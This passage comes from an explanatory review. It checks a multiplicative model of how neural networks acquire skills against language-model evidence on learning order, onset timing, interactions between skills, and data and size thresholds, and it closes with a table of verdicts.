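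A formula can still be useful for prediction when its mechanism is uncertain. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores up to 12 hours to within one point for all five agents. However, the average was already well into its rise by 6.5 hours, and forecasting it from there is much easier than predicting when a single skill will leave its plateau.

To choose between mechanisms, the team ran a separate experiment on 17 tasks. One agent either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six fresh two-hour attempts, keeping only the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. This experiment, which changed the conditions rather than comparing fits, is good evidence that repeated independent attempts aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the logistic formula is correct.

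The same ambiguity exists among multiplicative models. If a skill's strength is the product of three parameters that each start at 0.1, its starting strength is 0.001. With a target of 1, its slope at the midpoint is 5.4 per unit of natural log time, compared with 1.7 for a product of two parameters with the same starting strength. A researcher who assumed two parameters would wrongly infer from the steeper curve that the starting strength was below a billionth.

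A well-measured curve can rule out steady improvement from the start of training, and fits to many skills can show whether their slopes are equal. Getting evidence for a product of parameters requires changing the starting weights. Under gradient descent at a constant learning rate, making the starting values of both parameters ten times smaller adds 4.6 to c, which delays the midpoint and increases the slope by 1.15. Making the skill ten times rarer should make the midpoint come ten times later and leave the slope unchanged. Researchers could test both predictions in small networks, where they control the starting weights and the data and can save checkpoints as often as they like.

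## How far language models match the predictions

The multiplicative model makes five claims that researchers could check on language models:

- Frequent skills appear before rare ones.
- A skill's onset time is inversely proportional to its frequency.
- The progress of one skill has no effect on another.
- Each skill needs a fixed number of its own examples, so the total amount of data required is also inversely proportional to its frequency.
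- Larger models add skills in order of frequency, and every skill takes up the same share of the network's capacity.

Nam and colleagues tested these claims on sparse parity and left language to future work, in which they planned to treat the complex skills of language as sums of simpler, independent ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since then. Such a test would need a list of skills, a count of how often each one appears in the training text, and a measurement of every skill at many checkpoints. In the parity experiments, the researchers chose the skills and their frequencies themselves. In ordinary text, facts are the easiest skills to count, because a program can find the passages that mention both a country and its capital. Counting the sentences that require a skill such as resolving a pronoun is much harder.

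### Frequent facts and frequent words

Language models tend to learn frequent facts first. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in OLMo's training text with the probability that the model recalls them. At 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, this probability was weakly correlated with the logarithm of frequency. By step 30,000, after about 125 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.95.

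The multiplicative model predicts the direction of this relation but not its shape. At any checkpoint, skills above a certain frequency should be near full strength and skills below it near zero. If every fact starts at a thousandth of its target strength, a 1.9-fold increase in frequency takes a fact from 10% to 90% of that target. The measured probability instead rises roughly in a straight line with log frequency, which suggests that the language model learns some facts earlier than others that are just as frequent. The high correlation is for averages over many facts, so it doesn't mean that frequency predicts each fact well.

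*LMEnt* (2025) checked every 20,000 steps which facts a model had gained and lost. The model again did better on frequent facts, but frequency alone did not determine what it learned and forgot. When a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to its subject may also matter. The multiplicative model does not include forgetting. If a skill's examples stop appearing, its two parameters stop changing, so its strength stays the same.

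Language models learn the frequencies of words and phrases in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering three architectures and two training datasets. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. In all the models, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words too closely, then those of short sequences, then those of longer ones.

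A long sequence is never more frequent than the shorter ones it contains, so this order is consistent with the first claim. But longer sequences are also more complicated, and the study can't show whether frequency or complexity explains the order. The phases are harder to reconcile with the multiplicative model, in which a skill's strength rises to its target and stays there. In the language models, reliance on a simple pattern grew too strong and was later corrected.

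Michaud and colleagues tested a related assumption, that skill frequencies in language follow a power law. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, and computed the gradient of the loss for each. Tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same internal mechanism, so they grouped these tokens and treated the size of each group as the frequency of a skill. From the way Pythia's loss falls with model size, they expected frequency to fall with rank to the power 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The multiplicative model's α could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, which is a weak constraint. The analysis also covers only a finished model, so it doesn't show when the model learned each skill.

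### A stable order across models

If frequency sets the order of learning, different models trained on similar text should learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues tested this with 91 tasks on models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 were composite, and most chained simple operations, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING".

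The researchers used about 20 checkpoints per model, all from within the first trillion training tokens, and gave credit only for exact answers. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy reached 80%. Models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Harder reasoning and most composite tasks came last.

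They then calculated the rank correlation between the orders of each pair of models. Over 45 pairs it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The paper says it has nine models, but 45 pairs imply ten. The table of correlations includes a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that the list of models omits.)

The correlation depends on how the researchers define learning. Tasks that a model never learned tie for last place, which raises the correlation between two models that fail at the same tasks. In an appendix that compares several definitions across 36 pairs, fixed accuracy thresholds gave average correlations of 0.86 and 0.79. When the threshold was half or 80% of a model's own best score, the averages fell to 0.53 and 0.50, and some pairs fell below 0.1.

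Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model whose best score is poor can reach half of that score early without being able to do the task. In the multiplicative model, both definitions would put skills in nearly the same order, but only because every skill eventually reaches full strength. In a real run, many scores are still far from their ceiling at the last checkpoint. The low correlations are therefore only weak evidence against the multiplicative model.

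The stable order is weak evidence that task frequency sets the order, because the researchers did not count how often the training text exercises each task. Differences in difficulty could also produce a stable order, and one pair of models suggests that they do. Amber trained on mostly natural language and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code, yet the correlation between their task orders was 0.87, above the average. If frequency alone set the order, the two models' orders should have differed more, unless the tasks have about the same relative frequencies in both mixtures.

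### Onset time and the 1/p rule

The best support for the second claim comes from *How do language models learn facts?*, in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on descriptions of made-up people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on sentences with new wording, so it could not succeed by memorising the text. The network quickly learned how common each answer was across the population. Its loss then stayed at the level of a model with no information about individuals, and it began to recall their attributes only later.

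Everyone in the population appeared equally often, so doubling the number of people halved the frequency of each. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, and therefore nearly inversely proportional to frequency. This dependence on frequency is stronger than other work suggests for the optimizer used, AdamW (a variant of Adam).

The cause could also be statistical rather than a product of small parameters. Zucchet and colleagues note that a network has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person, and they take the near-proportional growth as evidence for this explanation. This requirement would give the same 1/p rule without any feedback between parameters.

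The measurements are coarser for natural text with task examples mixed in. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters to decide which of two countries is larger. They varied the share of these comparisons in the training data. At each checkpoint, they measured how much each of three factors helped predict the model's answers: how often the text mentions each country, which country comes first in the question, and the countries' true areas.

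When comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, the true areas began to matter at about step 2,500. At 1%, they began to matter within the first 1,000 steps, and at 0.01% they still did not matter by the end of the run. Scaled from the 0.1% result, the 1/p rule predicts an onset at about step 250 for the 1% share, which the result is consistent with but does not confirm. For the 0.01% share, it predicts an onset at about step 25,000, so a shorter run could not distinguish a skill the model would learn later from one it would never learn.

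Chan and colleagues interpret the failure at 0.01% as a critical density, below which learning the task brings too little benefit for the model ever to learn it. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a similar floor in continued training of Pythia models. An ability formed in all ten runs above a certain concentration of relevant data and in none of the twelve below it. This is one independent researcher's work, with few runs per condition, and part of the theory rests on an assumption that Dong calls unproved.

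A real floor would contradict the 1/p rule, under which rare data only delay a skill. But a sharp threshold at one fixed length of training does not prove that a floor exists, because the logistic formula produces such a threshold without a floor. For a skill that starts at a millionth of its target, a 1.54-fold increase in frequency is enough to raise its final strength from 5% to 95% of the target. The abrupt change that Gu and colleagues found when they varied the mixing ratio therefore does not prove there is a floor either. To establish one, researchers would have to train far beyond the time the 1/p rule predicts and still find no learning.

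### Skills that depend on one another

In the multiplicative model, the equation for a skill contains only that skill's frequency and strength. A common composite skill should therefore appear before a rare component of it. If composites instead appear only after their components, regardless of frequency, their timing depends on quantities missing from the equation. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent sums of skills but not complex interactions among them. Capitalising the result of another operation is one such interaction, because the second step works on the output of the first.

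Liu and colleagues found that the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases it emerged before one component (a weak inversion), and in three it emerged before both (a strong inversion). All three strong inversions involved the task of giving a first letter. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, without ties, the composite would come last in about 25 of 76 cases. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because ties count as the expected order and are common with only 20 checkpoints.

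The order alone does not prove that learning the components helps a model learn the composite. To produce "RUNNING", a model usually has to form the word and capitalise it, so it will tend to score lower on the composite than on either operation alone, even if the two developed independently. In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) reanalysed released curves from four of the models and found that the compositional pattern weakened or reversed, depending on the measure, when each composite's components were compared with unrelated simple tasks.

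The models' internal activity also suggests that skills depend on one another. For each task, Liu and colleagues extracted a function vector, which summarizes the model's activity when it performs the task correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained between about 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model, with an average error of between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. When they were based only on simple tasks, the average error rose for every model, by 13.5 points overall. Composite tasks therefore share something that their components lack. If skills were independent, two tasks would follow similar curves only because they had similar frequencies and starting strengths. Shared internal mechanisms are a more likely reason, though the correlation does not prove it.

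Experiments that intervene in training give stronger evidence. Zucchet and colleagues saved the attention patterns of a network that had passed its plateau and imposed them on a new network from the start, which eliminated the plateau. To recall a person's attributes, the network must direct attention to the name, and it uses the same mechanism for everyone in the data. The plateau is therefore largely the time the network takes to learn this shared mechanism, rather than thousands of separate pairs of parameters.

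Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others. They attribute this to the more frequent people helping to build the shared mechanism. However, the plateau in the average loss would also shorten if the skills were independent, because the network would learn the more frequent people early. The same objection applies to their finding that training on part of the population first and then on everyone increased the total knowledge at the end. The extra training would improve the network's knowledge of the first group even if it didn't help the network learn about anyone else.

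Fine-tuning can damage what a language model has already learned, which cannot happen in the multiplicative model when it trains on new skills. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on new people only, the network lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage probably occurred in the feedforward layers, where facts about different people share weights.

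Chan and colleagues observed a different kind of interaction. Their models first tended to choose the country that the text mentioned more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, before using the true areas. Increasing the share of comparisons in the training data shortened the second phase, which disappeared at a 1% share. With that share unchanged, the models learned the correct method sooner when the text mentioned all countries about equally often, though selecting text to balance the countries may have changed its content in other ways. The multiplicative model has no rival strategies, since an unlearned skill contributes almost nothing to the output.

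In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, where the task was to produce the next step of a derivation. They then replaced the vocabulary, kept the internal layers, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of English web text. For comparison, they trained an identical model on the English text alone.

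On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model trained on logic first needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English to reach an average accuracy of 80%. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model without logic. The same amount of earlier training on sorting and set operations gave 76.8%, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. The models with and without logic read the same English text, so each skill appeared equally often for both, but they learned at different speeds.

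The multiplicative model could account for this only if logic training had raised the starting strengths of the language skills. That is hard to believe for tasks such as forming plurals, since the logic data contained no English. A more natural explanation is that several language skills share mechanisms, some of which logic training had already built. The figure of 36 billion tokens is imprecise, however, because the model without logic training ended below 80%, so it must have crossed that level and then fallen back. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%.

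Dong reports an interaction in the opposite direction. The longer a Pythia model trained without the data for an ability, the longer it later took to learn it, until it could no longer learn it at all. In the multiplicative model, the parameters of a skill without examples keep their starting values, so a late start does not slow or prevent learning. The finding that late tokens take about as many steps to rise as early ones also counts against independent skills.

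### Thresholds in data and model size

No published experiment tests the data prediction on a language model. To test it, researchers would have to train models on fixed datasets of different sizes until more training no longer helped, then check whether skills of different frequencies all required the same number of examples. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so the amount of data and the length of training increase together.

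The biography experiment comes closest to such a test. If the plateau's length is proportional to the number of people, each person appears about the same number of times before the plateau ends, which is what a fixed requirement per skill would produce. But every biography was new, so the experiment could not separate a shortage of examples from a shortage of training steps. All the people also appeared equally often, whereas the prediction is about skills that occur at different frequencies in the same dataset.

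No one has tested the prediction for model size by finding the smallest language model that can learn each of many skills and comparing those sizes with the skills' frequencies. In related work, Gu and colleagues found a power law between model size and the frequency that a fact needs for a model to learn it. The multiplicative model also implies a power law. A network with N hidden units learns skills up to a rank proportional to N, so the rarest skill it learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α+1)). But any model that uses limited capacity where it reduces the loss most will have a frequency threshold that depends on its size, so the agreement in form does not single out the multiplicative model.

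Other results on size are mixed. Chan and colleagues tracked when four OLMo-2 models trained on natural text learned to compare countries' areas. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to do it. The model with 13 billion learned after about a trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion after about 400 billion. A threshold between 7 and 13 billion parameters fits the prediction, but the multiplicative model does not explain why the largest model learned sooner than the 13-billion one, when both had room for the skill. There was only one run per size, and results at a fixed size can vary with the random seed. In the biography experiments, the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

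Michaud and colleagues also examined how the loss on individual tokens changed across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss dropped at one size for some tokens, as the prediction implies, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but concede that learning may instead be a smooth process without discrete skills. They also note that larger networks learn more from the same data, whereas in their model, as in the multiplicative one, parameters and data impose separate limits.

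### Verdicts

| Prediction | Evidence from language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent skills come first | Models recall frequent facts sooner, but *LMEnt* found that frequency alone does not determine learning | Supported as a tendency, mainly for facts |
| Models trained on similar text learn skills in a similar order | Average rank correlation of 0.81 between models (Liu and colleagues) | Supported, but difficulty could be the cause |
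| Onset time is inversely proportional to frequency | Nearly true for equally frequent people in invented biographies (Zucchet and colleagues); reports of a minimum frequency remain inconclusive | Supported in one artificial setting, not measured in natural text |
| Skills do not affect one another | Shared attention mechanism and rapid forgetting (Zucchet and colleagues); faster learning after logic training (Cheng and colleagues) | Contradicted |
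| Total data needed is inversely proportional to frequency | No matching test; each person in the biographies needs a roughly constant number of appearances | Untested |
| Larger models add skills in order of frequency, at equal cost | No matching test; a power law links threshold frequency to size (Gu and colleagues), but a larger model also learned sooner (Chan and colleagues) | Untested |
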